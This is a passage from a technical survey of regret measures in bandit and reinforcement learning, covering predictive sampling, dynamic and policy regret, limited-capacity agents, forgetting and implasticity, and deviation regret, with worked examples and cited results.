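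Thompson sampling does much worse. At every step, it draws a possible bias for the second coin from its current beliefs. Because the coin is probably new, the draw is 1 with probability at least 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and since 1 beats 0.99, the agent then tosses the second coin. That coin lands heads with probability at most 0.505, whatever the agent has seen so far. The agent's average reward is therefore at most

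$$0.495\times0.505+0.505\times0.99\approx0.75.$$

The agent keeps giving up reward to get information that becomes useless almost immediately. Versions of Thompson sampling with sliding windows, discounting or change detection don't solve this problem, because they give the agent a better estimate of the second coin's current bias, which is the wrong thing to learn about.

Thompson sampling can do even worse when there are more coins. Suppose there are 999 replaceable coins besides the known one, and only 1% of the coins in the bag always land heads. At nearly every step, Thompson sampling draws a bias of 1 for at least one of the 999, so it almost never tosses the known coin. It earns at most 0.02 a step on average, when it could earn 0.99. Liu and colleagues prove that this difference can get arbitrarily close to 1 point a step.

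### Predictive sampling

Their alternative, *predictive sampling*, has the agent draw a possible future instead of possible current biases. This future is a complete sequence of rewards for every action from the next step onwards. The agent then works out the expected reward of each action now, given that future, and takes the action with the highest.

Because the second coin can be replaced, its future tosses reveal very little about its current chance of heads. An agent that has never tossed it estimates that chance at 0.505 if it imagines the next toss landing heads, and 0.495 if it imagines tails. Both are far below 0.99, so the agent always tosses the first coin. If the second coin were never replaced, an imagined future of nothing but heads would imply a current chance of 1, and the agent would toss it. In a stationary bandit, an endless sequence of future rewards reveals the reward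 distributions completely, and Liu and colleagues prove that predictive sampling then behaves exactly like Thompson sampling.

Their regret bound counts only information that helps to predict later rewards. The *predictive information* at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t=\mathbb{I}(R_{t+1:\infty};R_t\mid R_{1:t-1}),$$

which is how much the current rewards of all the actions reveal about future rewards, beyond what past rewards have already revealed. With $K$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of predictive sampling is at most

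$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\,T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t}.$$

The comparator here sees all the rewards that come after the current step. In a stationary bandit, it learns only the biases from them, which the comparator in ordinary regret also knows. The total predictive information is then at most the entropy of the reward distribution, and if that entropy is finite, regret per step goes to zero. If the environment instead redraws every action's chance of reward at every step, the predictive information and the regret bound are both zero. In intermediate cases, each step usually brings some new information about the future, and the bound grows in proportion to $T$.

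For example, suppose the known coin has a bias of 0.9 and the other coin is replaced with probability 0.9 at each step. The predictive information is about 0.005 nats a step, which limits the regret of predictive sampling to about 0.07 a step. Compared with the best agent, Thompson sampling loses at least 0.16 a step and random choice loses at least 0.2. Liu and colleagues find that the bound proves predictive sampling better than random choice when the replacement probability is above 0.78, and better than Thompson sampling when it is above 0.85. But the bound is loose. In this example, predictive sampling plays perfectly whenever the replacement probability is above 0.2, because its estimate for the second coin never reaches 0.9.

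Predictive sampling isn't always optimal. In the example with action 1 at 0.8, a predictive sampling agent with no information about action 2's current value will try it about half the time if $q$ is below 0.4, but trying it is worthwhile only if $q$ is below 0.25. Liu and colleagues also describe a case where the method ignores how long information lasts. An arm's reward always equals its mean, which the environment redraws periodically. The next reward then usually reveals the current mean exactly, so predictive sampling mostly treats the arm as Thompson sampling would, whether the mean lasts for ten steps or a thousand.

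The experiments use arms whose mean rewards drift around a long-run average. Each arm's *persistence*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of any deviation from that average that remains at the next step. Predictive sampling had a higher average reward than Thompson sampling over 1,000 steps in 15 combinations of persistence for two arms, with values from 0.1 to 0.9. A 2,000-step test also included the restarting algorithm Rexp3 and UCB with a sliding window or discounting. One arm averaged 0.65 with a persistence of 0.1, and the other averaged 0.55 with a persistence of 0.99. Predictive sampling again earned the most. It chose the second arm less often than the other methods designed for changing rewards did, and mostly when that arm was doing well.

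In this test, each arm's mean typically strays from its average by about 0.15. Thompson sampling draws values with that same spread for any arm it has no information about, even when information about that arm would be useful only briefly. Predictive sampling uses a spread of 0.14 for the slow arm but only about 0.012 for the fast one, so it explores almost exclusively the slow arm, where the results will still be useful later. The comparison favours predictive sampling, which was given each arm's average, persistence and noise. Rexp3 was given only the variation budget, and the two versions of UCB only the number of changes. The experiments don't show how well predictive sampling would do if it also had to learn these numbers.

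### The order of agents and the meaning of zero

Dynamic regret would have revealed Thompson sampling's failure with the replaceable coin. The comparator earns 0.995 a step there, so an agent that always tosses the first coin has a regret of 0.005, while Thompson sampling has a regret of at least 0.245. Within any one environment, regret is the same benchmark minus each agent's expected reward, so the agent with the lowest regret always has the highest expected reward. Liu and colleagues write that dynamic regret can fail to distinguish optimal agents from the rest, but this is true only for someone who sees one agent's regret and has no other agent's to compare it with.

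Under dynamic regret, even the best possible agent can have a regret above zero. If $q$ is 1 in the first example, the best agent has a regret of 0.1 and one that chooses at random has 0.25. The order is correct, but we can't tell from the 0.1 alone whether the agent could still gain 0.1 points a step or nothing.

Comparing dynamic regret across environments can mislead because the unavoidable part differs from one environment to the next. Suppose agent X has a dynamic regret of 0.10 in a world where no agent can do better, and 0.09 in a world of fixed coins, where zero regret is possible. Agent Y has 0.11 in the first world and zero in the second. X has the lower worst-case regret, 0.10 against 0.11. But after subtracting the unavoidable 0.10 in the first world, X's worst case is 0.09 and Y's is 0.01. A designer who minimises worst-case dynamic regret could therefore choose the wrong agent.

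This is consistent with the theorems about dynamic regret under a variation budget. Those theorems hold for any fixed sequence of mean rewards within the budget, but they guarantee vanishing regret only if the total variation $V$ grows more slowly than time. In the first example, action 2's mean changes by 1 with probability $q/2$ at each step, so $V$ is about $qT/2$ and the bound for Rexp3 is linear in $T$. Liu and colleagues point out that the bound also keeps rising as $q$ approaches 1, even though the bandit approaches one with two fixed coins.

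A theorem about fixed sequences can't reflect this, because it assigns no probabilities to the sequences. If action 2's chance alternated between 0 and 1, $V$ would be even larger, but an agent that noticed the pattern could earn 0.9 a step, so 0.9 is a reasonable benchmark for that sequence. The benchmark becomes unreachable only when the jumps are unpredictable.

Changing the benchmark doesn't always make regret vanish. Liu and colleagues construct a bandit with two actions, each with a chance of reward of either 0 or 1. The environment redraws the first action's chance with probability 1/2 at each step and the second action's chance at every step. A comparator that sees all past rewards earns 0.625 per step, as does one that sees all future rewards. An agent learns about the first action only by taking it, and even the best possible agent earns about 0.58 per step. They prove that no agent's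 regret can vanish here, and they accept that in such environments the useful part of a regret bound is the constant in front of $T$, which distinguishes weak algorithms from strong ones.

### A comparator that can't see the hidden state

Another repair is to let the comparator know how the world works but not what state it is in. Trella, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits*, do this for problems such as a health app whose users become more or less engaged for reasons that nobody can measure. A hidden number $z_t$ drifts over time, with each value depending on the previous $k$ values plus fresh noise. The reward for action $a$ is

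$$r_t=\beta_0(a)+\beta_1(a)\,z_t+\epsilon_t,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is more noise. The usual comparator would see $z_t$ before choosing. Theirs knows all the fixed numbers in the model and the noise in every past reward, but it has to predict $z_t$.

Trella and colleagues justify the change with an extreme case. Suppose $z_t$ is a new draw from a standard normal distribution at every step. Action 1 gives a reward of $z_t$ and action 2 gives $1-z_t$. An agent that knows these rules but not $z_t$ can do no better than always take action 2, which averages 1 point a step. Action 1 would have been better whenever $z_t$ is above 1/2, which is about 31% of the time. (Trella and colleagues write that the agent is wrong about 70% of the time, but that is how often it is right.) A comparator that sees $z_t$ averages about 1.40 points a step, so the best agent's regret against it grows by about 0.40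 a step indefinitely. The weaker comparator also always takes action 2, so the best agent has zero regret against it.

Trella and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret against this comparator is at most of order $k\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, if the agent knows $k$. In simulations with two actions and 200 steps, it had lower regret than ordinary UCB, even when it assumed the wrong $k$. But the proof also assumes that the agent's total error in estimating past noise grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$. No agent can meet this condition when the hidden number and the rewards both receive fresh noise at every step, because a surprisingly high reward could come from either source, and more experience doesn't remove the ambiguity.

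The comparator that Trella and colleagues propose still has some knowledge that no agent could acquire. Suppose one action gives an average reward of $z_t$ and the other gives $-z_t$, where $z_t$ is a hidden number that keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next. The noise in $z_t$ and the noise in the rewards each have a standard deviation of 1. A comparator that sees $z_t$ averages a reward of about 1.83 a step, and Trella and colleagues' weaker comparator averages about 1.65. An agent that knows every fixed number in the model and uses its own rewards as well as possible averages about 1.55. Switching to the weaker comparator therefore cuts this agent's regret by nearly two-thirds, but leaves about 0.10 a step.

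To remove the rest, we must also take away the comparator's access to past noise, so that it knows the fixed numbers but has to estimate the hidden state from rewards, as the agent does. An agent that learns the fixed numbers can then catch up with it. In this example, the benchmark is easy to calculate because both actions reveal the same amount about $z_t$. When some actions reveal more than others, the comparator also has to decide when to explore, and calculating its reward means solving the same problem the agent faces. Liu and colleagues accept a benchmark that is slightly too high because comparing agents with an optimal one, though informative, would make regret much harder to analyse.

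## Why does a limited agent keep regretting in a world that never changes?

The best agents in the previous examples could remember everything they had seen. Real agents have limited memory, and this alone can keep them regretting even in a world that never changes.

Kumar and colleagues show this with a stream of bits. The first bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each later bit differs from the one before it with a fixed probability $p$. The agent guesses each bit before seeing it and earns one point for each correct guess. Suppose the agent doesn't know $p$ and initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

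A comparator that knows $p$ guesses a change if $p$ is above 1/2 and no change otherwise. It is right with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger, so it earns an average of 0.75 a step. An agent with unlimited memory can count how often the bits have changed, so it eventually learns whether $p$ is above 1/2, and its regret vanishes.

Now suppose the agent can carry only one bit of memory from each step to the next, and uses it to store the latest bit. It can't count changes, so after a million steps it has no more information about $p$ than it had at the start. If it always guesses that the bit will stay the same, it is right with probability $1-p$, which averages 0.5. Always guessing a change also averages 0.5. Either way, its regret averages 0.25 per step, however long it runs.

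### Information capacity

Kumar and colleagues call everything that an agent keeps from its history its *agent state*, $U_t$. The agent chooses its action using only $U_t$, and then works out $U_{t+1}$ from $U_t$, the action and the new observation. Its *information capacity*, $C$, is an upper limit on the entropy of this state at every step:

$$\sup_t\mathbb{H}(U_t)\le C.$$

For the agent with one bit, $C$ is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An agent with a fixed capacity that keeps tossing a coin eventually has to round the average result it stores, because the number of possible averages grows with the number of tosses.

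Information capacity differs from hardware size. A neural network with $N$ parameters of $K$ nats each could physically hold $NK$ nats, but Kumar and colleagues argue that trained networks usually retain far less from their data, because much of the space only makes training easier. Capacity is also separate from computing power in principle, but in common designs the two rise together, since a larger network needs more computation at every step and a larger external memory takes longer to search.

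Kumar and colleagues state that storing the latest bit is optimal for an agent with one bit of capacity. However, a one-bit agent that stores its guess instead does better when every $p$ is equally likely. After a correct guess it repeats the guess, and after a wrong one it tosses a coin to pick the next. Its next guess is therefore correct with probability $1-p$ after a correct guess and 1/2 after a wrong one, so in the long run a share $1/(1+2p)$ of its guesses are correct. That share is 0.83 when $p$ is 0.1 and 0.36 when $p$ is 0.9, an average of about 0.60. An agent that always guesses "no change" averages 0.50 over the same two values. Over all values of $p$, the agent that stores its guess averages $(\ln 3)/2$, or about 0.55.

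An agent with more memory can store the last few bits and guess a change if the bit changed on most of the recent steps. An agent that remembers the last $n$ steps in this way, where $n$ is odd, has a regret of $1/(4(n+2))$ per step.

| What the agent stores | Bits of memory | Average reward | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest bit | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Its own guess | 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
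| Last two bits | 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Last four bits | 4 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Last six bits | 6 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Everything | Unlimited | 0.75 | 0 |

For the unlimited agent, $p$ is a useful learning target. The agent that stores only the latest bit can never learn enough about $p$ to compete with a comparator that knows it. Kumar and colleagues instead interpret the latest bit as this agent's target, which changes at every step. This describes what the agent does but doesn't test it, because a comparator told only the latest bit has no advantage over the agent, so the regret is zero.

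### Tracking in a stationary world

Kumar and colleagues also imagine an agent that forecasts electricity prices in a world with two seasons, each with its own fixed rule for prices. An agent with a large network learns both rules and then has nothing more to learn. If the network can hold only one rule, the agent has to learn each rule again when its season returns.

*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) compares two kinds of learner in unchanging worlds. A *converging* learner looks for the single best setting of its parameters and stays there, while a *tracking* learner keeps adjusting them to recent experience. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes the experiments in detail.

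The first world has ten adjacent black places and ten adjacent white ones. The agent wanders at random and sometimes looks at the colour of the place it is in. It has to predict the probability of seeing black. Its entire memory is one number, $w$, from which it predicts $y=1/(1+e^{-w})$. After each look, the agent adds $\alpha(s-y)$ to $w$, where $s$ is 1 for black and 0 for white, and $\alpha$ is the *step size*.

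The best fixed prediction is a 50% chance of black, which has an average log-loss of 0.69 a look. With a step size of 8, an agent that starts at 50% and sees black raises its prediction to 98%. This is usually a good prediction because the agent will probably still be among the black places at its next look. If it sees white, its prediction drops to 2%. When the agent looked on 80% of steps, tracking with this step size reduced the average loss to 0.10. When it looked on only 20% of steps, it had more time to wander between looks, and the lowest loss was 0.45. Very large step sizes did worse than the fixed prediction because the agent's predictions became so extreme that they took many looks to reverse. An agent that always knew where it was would have no loss, so even the best of these tracking agents has a regret of 0.10 a look.

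The second world is Go on a five-by-five board. Both players estimated their chance of winning from small patterns of stones. The converging player learned one set of weights by playing 250,000 games against itself and kept those weights. The tracking player started every game with random weights and, before each move, played 10,000 games against itself from the current position. This let it find exceptions. Koop shows a position in which a stone in the centre, usually a good move, loses the game and a stone near the corner wins it.

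The tracking player won 62.5% of 200 games when the patterns covered single points, 80.5% when they also covered two-by-two squares, and 86.5% when they went up to three-by-three squares. It used less than half the computing time of its opponent. But this is not a clean test of limited memory, because the tracking player also looked ahead from the current position. Its advantage also grew as the patterns became more detailed, when it should have shrunk if limited memory were the only cause. Koop suggests that with detailed patterns both players come close to perfect play, where a small adjustment to the current game is enough to win.

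Permanent knowledge was still useful. Koop reports a later experiment in which Silver's program played against GnuGo, a free Go program, at its weakest level. It won 5% of games with only permanent weights, 18% with only temporary weights, and 32% with both.

Sutton and colleagues' third result was that letting agents adjust their own step size greatly affected long-run performance in the black-and-white world. It made only a small difference in a similar problem where converging was best.

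### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is much bigger than any agent in it. An agent may therefore lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, and should keep updating an approximate one. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues formalize the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025). They argue that information capacity is hard to measure or enforce outside simple examples, and that a limit imposed by the analyst hides the benefits of making an agent larger.

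They therefore place the agent inside its environment, a kind of computer that can run any program and follows the same local rule everywhere. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid in which each cell turns black or white depending on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a program running in a finite part of the grid. However large it is, its environment is larger, and some behaviour is always beyond the agent's capacity.

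To show that such an agent has to keep learning, Lewandowski and colleagues give it a special goal called *interactivity*:

$$\mathbb{K}(\text{future behaviour})-\mathbb{K}(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour}),$$

where $\mathbb{K}$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Interactivity is high if the agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour predictable. Nobody can compute $\mathbb{K}$ in general, so in practice they use prediction errors. They take the error of a predictor that stops learning now and subtract the error of one that continues to learn. They prove that finite capacity limits how well an agent can pursue this practical version of the goal, and that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal.

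The second part of the theorem follows almost directly from the choice of goal, because if the predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and their difference is zero. The theorem doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary reward must keep learning just because the world is bigger than the agent. If coin A always lands heads and coin B never does, an agent with one bit of memory can find coin A and stop learning, however complicated the rest of the world is.

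Pursuing interactivity is still a demanding test of learning methods. In an experiment where each agent saw only its own actions, deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and deeper ones reached higher levels. A deep network with standard nonlinear units failed to sustain it.

### Forgetting and implasticity

An agent can lack useful information because it dropped the information or never took it in. Kumar and colleagues call these *forgetting* and *implasticity*. They measure both for a forecaster whose reward is the negative log-loss.

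The best forecast from the agent state $U_t$ is worse than the best forecast from the full history $H_t$ by

$$\mathbb{I}(O_{t+1};H_t\mid U_t),$$

which is the information about the next observation that is in the history but missing from the state. An agent that uses its state badly has an additional error. If the joint probabilities of the agent's states and observations don't depend on the date, the missing information in the long run is the sum of two terms:

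$$\underbrace{\mathbb{I}(O_{s+1:\infty};U_{s-1}\mid U_s,O_s)}_{\text{forgetting}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{I}(O_{s+1:\infty};O_s\mid U_s)}_{\text{implasticity}}.$$

Forgetting is the information about the future that was in the agent's previous state but is in neither its new state nor the latest observation. Implasticity is the information about the future that is in the latest observation but missing from the new state. Both include only information about the future, so an agent loses nothing by forgetting facts that will never matter again.

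A forecaster that knows $p$ has an average loss of 0.5 nats a step on the stream of bits. An agent that stores only the latest bit has to forecast 50%, which has a loss of 0.693 nats a step, so its lasting error is 0.193 nats. All of this error is forgetting. The agent takes in each new bit completely but overwrites the previous one, and it needed both to see whether the bit had changed. An agent that stored the first bit and ignored the rest would have the same error in the long run, but all of it would be implasticity.

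Most agents have some of each. Kumar and colleagues study an agent that follows a hidden number $\theta_t$, which drifts according to a fixed rule:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\eta\,\theta_t+V_{t+1},\qquad Y_{t+1}=\theta_t+W_{t+1}.$$

The agent sees only $Y$, which is the hidden number plus noise $W$. The closer $\eta$ is to 1, the more slowly the hidden number changes, while the fresh noise $V$ keeps its variance at 1. The agent stores a single number and updates it by

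$$U_{t+1}=U_t+\alpha(Y_{t+1}-U_t)+Q_{t+1}.$$

$\alpha$ is the step size again, and $Q$ is random noise that stands for rounding error. An agent with less capacity has to round more coarsely, so its $Q$ is larger.

With a larger step size, the agent takes in more of each new observation but also overwrites more of what it knew. Forgetting therefore increases and implasticity decreases, although both trends reverse slightly as $\alpha$ approaches 1. If $W$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best step size is about 0.59 when $\eta$ is 0.9, and about 0.25 when $\eta$ is 0.99. The hidden number changes more slowly at the higher $\eta$, so old observations stay useful for longer and the agent should overwrite less of what it learned from them.

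Kumar and colleagues prove that the best step size doesn't depend on the agent's capacity. With a capacity of $C$, observations account for a share $1-e^{-2C}$ of the variation in $U$, whatever the step size, and rounding accounts for the rest. The share from observations is 98% for a capacity of 2 nats and 63% for half a nat. Less capacity therefore makes every step size worse without changing which one is best. When $\eta$ is 0.9, the lasting error at the best step size is about 0.012 nats a step with a capacity of 2 nats and about 0.19 with half a nat. The analysis leaves out the memory an agent would need to learn the step size for itself.

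### Agents that never stop learning

A tracking agent's parameters keep changing, but the rule that changes them may stay the same forever, so whether the agent ever stops learning depends on what counts as learning. In 2023, David Abel and co-authors proposed a definition that requires choosing a *basis*, which is a fixed set of policies, and describes the agent as searching through it. A *learning rule* picks one policy from the basis after each history. As Kumar and colleagues explain the definition, the agent converges if it settles on one policy and follows it from then on, and it learns continually if it never settles.

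Whether an agent counts as still learning depends on the basis. If the basis contains the policies "always guess 0" and "always guess 1", the agent that always guesses the latest bit will repeat switches between them whenever the bit changes, so it never stops learning. If the basis contains "guess no change" and "guess a change", the same agent follows the first policy from the start and never learns anything. The unlimited agent also switches forever under the first basis, but under the second it settles on the better policy once it has learned enough about $p$.

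Kumar and colleagues call the definition subjective for this reason, and they also call learning targets subjective. The second basis is more informative here because it distinguishes the agent that learns about $p$ from the one that doesn't. But we can only know this if we already know that $p$ is what matters.

*Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) treats finite memory and lasting plasticity as basic requirements for a continual learner. It uses a measure of plasticity that Abel and co-authors proposed in 2025, which needs no basis. The measure is the largest amount of information that passes from an agent's observations into its actions in any environment of a given set. This measures how responsive an agent is, not how well it learns. Suppose the set includes a stream of fair coin tosses. An agent that always repeats the latest bit learns nothing about $p$, but it gets the highest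 score possible for an agent with two actions because each of its actions passes on a full bit of new information.

### Comparators with limits of their own

One possible repair is to limit the comparator as well. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) proves a guarantee of this kind for environments of any complexity.

Their agent sorts all possible histories into a limited number of situations, using a rule the designer supplies. For each action in each situation, it counts how often it has taken that action and estimates the discounted reward that will follow. It always takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimates are optimistic for actions the agent has seldom tried, as in an upper-confidence rule.

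Dong and colleagues measure regret by comparing the reward at each step with $\lambda_\pi$, the long-run average reward of a reference policy $\pi$. They group reference policies by *averaging time*, the smallest number $\tau$ such that, after any history, the policy's expected average reward over the next $T$ steps is within $\tau/T$ of $\lambda_\pi$ for every $T$. If a policy has an averaging time of 100, its expected average reward over 10,000 steps is within 0.01 of $\lambda_\pi$. A policy with a long averaging time takes longer to evaluate, so the agent needs more experience to compete with that policy.

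The time the agent needs to approach its final performance is at most polynomial in the complexity of its own set of situations and the time it takes to evaluate the best policy it can represent. This bound doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment, whereas the bound for UCRL2 grows with the environment's number of states. In return, the guarantee allows some regret to persist. The agent's final loss per step is at most a constant multiple of the *distortion*, which measures how inaccurately the agent's situations predict the highest discounted reward it could still obtain.

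Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a service station that has room for one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 a step and always finishes within the step, while slow service is free but has a 50% chance of finishing in each step. New customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen had a long wait. The agent distinguishes only two situations, customer present or absent, so it can't keep track of the station's reputation. The highest possible profit is $0.50 a step, which the station earns by always using fast service. Averaged over 200 simulations, the agent's profits eventually rose as it learned that fast service brings in more customers. Two simpler agents started with slow service, looked for evidence that a faster rate would be more profitable, and never switched. A very coarse view of a complex world was enough here because the best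 policy is simple.

In the stream of bits, an agent whose view is too coarse keeps regretting forever. Suppose $p$ is 0.1 and the designer's rule puts every history into the same situation. Guessing 0 earns 0.9 on average after a 0 and 0.1 after a 1, so a single estimate of what that guess earns must be wrong by at least 0.4 in one of the two cases. The agent can earn only 0.5 a step, while the best policy earns 0.9. Its regret therefore stays at 0.4 a step against the best policy, but is zero against the best policy that ignores the history.

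If the designer's rule instead distinguishes histories by their latest bit, the agent can learn whether to guess a change, and no loss has to remain. It sees the same part of the stream as the agent with one bit of memory, but it also keeps estimates and counts, and the counts grow forever. Dong and colleagues therefore limit which situations the agent can tell apart, while Kumar and colleagues limit everything it remembers. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that also has to round or discard its estimates.

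### The best agent of a given size

A benchmark matched to an agent's information capacity would be the highest average reward that any agent with that capacity could earn. Regret against this benchmark would separate the reward an agent loses because of its design from the reward it loses because of its limited capacity.

Even the size of a neural network is hard to establish. Lewandowski and colleagues list experiments that limit an agent's storage, the expressive power of its network, its computation or its energy use. Each limit gives a different benchmark. An agent that stores a lot of data and does little computation may have low regret relative to agents with the same computing budget but high regret relative to agents with the same storage.

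The best agent for a given capacity is usually unknown, even when the capacity is known exactly. Kumar and colleagues, who propose average reward under a computational limit as the objective, expect the exact optimum to be intractable to find even in simple environments. If an analyst mistook the agent that stores the latest bit for the best possible agent with one bit of memory, the benchmark would be 0.50 a step, and the agent that stores its guess would have a regret of about −0.05.

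The analyst can still put limits on the unknown benchmark. Kumar and colleagues prove that an agent's memory can improve its forecasts by at most the entropy of its state, compared with having no data. This bound is useful when the agent's memory is small compared with what there is to know, but not in the stream of bits. There, the bound for one bit of memory is 0.69 nats a step, while even knowing $p$ would improve the forecasts by only 0.19.

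Comparing an agent with a better one of the same size shows the minimum share of its regret that comes from its design. Some agent with one bit of memory earns 0.55, so at least 0.05 of the latest-bit agent's regret of 0.25 comes from its design. The other 0.20 may come from its size, or there may be a better design that nobody has found. A second bit of memory would reduce the regret to 0.08, so adding a bit, where possible, helps more than switching to the better one-bit agent.

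## Can regret be judged from the situations an agent actually reached?

In many settings, an agent's actions change what happens next. There are then two ways to work out what another policy would have earned. We can keep the agent's actual history and change only its action at each step, or we can replay the whole run under the other policy, including how its actions would have changed later situations.

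Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, describe a game in which the two methods give different results. If the agent's last two actions were the same, it earns 0.5 for repeating that action and 1 for changing it. If they were different, it earns 0 whatever it does next.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, A and B, and its rewards depend on its past actions. If it always plays A, it earns 0.5 a step, but at any step it could have earned 1 by playing B. If we keep its history fixed, always playing B would earn 1 a step, so the agent's regret is 0.5 a step. But an agent that had really played B every time would also have earned only 0.5 a step. An agent that alternates between A and B earns nothing. At each step in its history, the other action would also have earned nothing, so its regret is zero, even though it could have earned 0.5 a step by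 always playing A.

| Agent | Reward per step | Regret with history kept | Regret with run replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, … | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B, … | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, A, B, B, … | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0 |

Arora, Dinitz and their co-authors conclude that no agent can do well on both measures in this game. The third agent in the table is an exception. It alternates between earning 1 and 0, and it passes both tests. If changing action earned 0.9 instead of 1, this agent would average only 0.45, and the conclusion would hold for every agent.

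### Policy regret

Static regret usually gives the comparator the same history as the agent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that no agent could earn this benchmark, because the world would have to react to one sequence of actions while the agent played another. An agent can also keep its static regret low without earning anything. Suppose one action makes every action earn nothing on the next step. An agent that keeps playing it earns nothing, but neither does any comparator with the same history, so the agent's regret stops growing.

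They propose *policy regret*, which replays the whole run. Write $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ for the reward at step $t$ after the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$, and $A_1,\dots,A_T$ for the agent's own actions. Policy regret is

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a,\dots,a)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(A_1,\dots,A_t)\right].$$

If past actions have no effect on rewards, this is the same as static regret.

No agent can guarantee vanishing policy regret in a world where rewards can depend on every past action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with worlds like the two-door world, in which the agent's first action decides whether every later step earns 1 point or nothing. However the agent chooses its first action, its policy regret persists in at least one such world. Its static regret is zero, because the agent's actions make no difference after the first step.

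The world can also react gradually. Suppose it copies the calculations of EXP3, the algorithm that Rexp3 restarts, and sets each arm's loss to the probability that EXP3 will pick it next. The probabilities then even out, so with two arms EXP3 loses half a point per step. An agent that always played the same arm would have lost less with each step, because the copied calculations would have moved probability to the other arm.

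Policy regret can vanish if rewards depend only on the current action and the previous $m$. The agent holds each action for a batch of $\tau$ steps, with $\tau$ greater than $m$, and passes the batch's average reward to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if it were the result of a single step. After the first $m$ steps of a batch, the world reacts exactly as if the agent had always played that action. If the bandit algorithm has a static regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ steps, the agent's policy regret is at most

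$$\tau R\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The first term comes from the bandit algorithm, which makes only $T/\tau$ choices. The second comes from the steps at the start of each batch when the previous action still has an effect, and the third allows for an unfinished batch at the end. For EXP3 with two arms, $m = 1$ and a million steps, the recommended batch is about 47 steps long and the bound is about 43,000 points, or 0.043 a step. The bound grows like $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for static regret.

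Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) that no bandit algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Their agent loses one point every time it changes action, so its reward depends on its previous action as well as its current one. The rewards of all actions rise and fall together at random, but one action is always slightly better. An agent that stays with one action can't tell whether a high reward is due to the action or to a good period for all of them. It has to switch to find out, and it loses a point each time.

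An agent that sees what every action would have earned can compare them without switching, so it can keep its regret to order $\sqrt T$ despite switching costs. But *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proves that when losses can drift, other ways of making them depend on the agent's recent actions can force regret of order $T^{2/3}$, even on an agent that sees everything.

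Limited memory is not enough when an opponent reacts to the agent's whole policy. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) gives the example of a government that learns to set taxes while its citizens respond, perhaps by moving to places with lower rates. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) evaluates the comparator's policy against the opponent's settled response, which is how the opponent would act after seeing that policy in $m$ episodes in a row.

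If the opponent's responses to different policies can be unrelated, the agent may have to try the policies one at a time. With two actions, five states and four steps per episode, there are about a million deterministic policies ($2^{20}$), and Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that policy regret can grow linearly for about that many episodes. They achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ by also assuming that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies.

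Vanishing static regret also implies vanishing policy regret when players react slowly to each other. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* shows this for two players who both have vanishing static regret and use *stable* algorithms, using a version of policy regret that replays only the last $m$ actions at each step. Stable means that a few different moves by one player would barely change the other's strategy. EXP3 is stable in this sense.

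### Deviations from the agent's own path

To calculate policy regret, we need to know how the world would have reacted throughout a run that never happened. An agent with only one life can't observe this. *Deviation regret* instead starts each comparison from a situation the agent actually reached.

The idea comes from repeated games. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020) defines a *deviation* as a systematic change to a player's strategy. A player has *hindsight rationality* with respect to a set of deviations if none of them would have improved its average result against the strategies the other players actually used.

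An *external* deviation, such as "always toss coin B", ignores what the agent was going to do. An *internal* deviation replaces one choice wherever it occurs, as in "toss coin C whenever you would have tossed coin A". Suppose coin C lands heads on odd steps, and coins A and B land heads on even steps. An agent that tosses A on odd steps and B on even steps earns 0.5 a step. Always tossing the same coin would also earn 0.5, so no external deviation would help. The internal deviation from A to C would earn 1 a step.

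Games with several moves allow more kinds of deviation. Morrill, Sarfati and their co-authors illustrate these with a driver who receives route recommendations. The driver might ignore the recommendations from a certain part of the city onwards, ignore them at a single intersection, or ignore them until reaching a certain area and follow them from there.

A larger set of deviations makes a harder test, but passing it takes more computation. Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* that a player with $n$ strategies has $n$ external deviations and about $n^2$ internal ones. In their experiments on benchmark games, algorithms designed for stronger types of deviation typically performed better.

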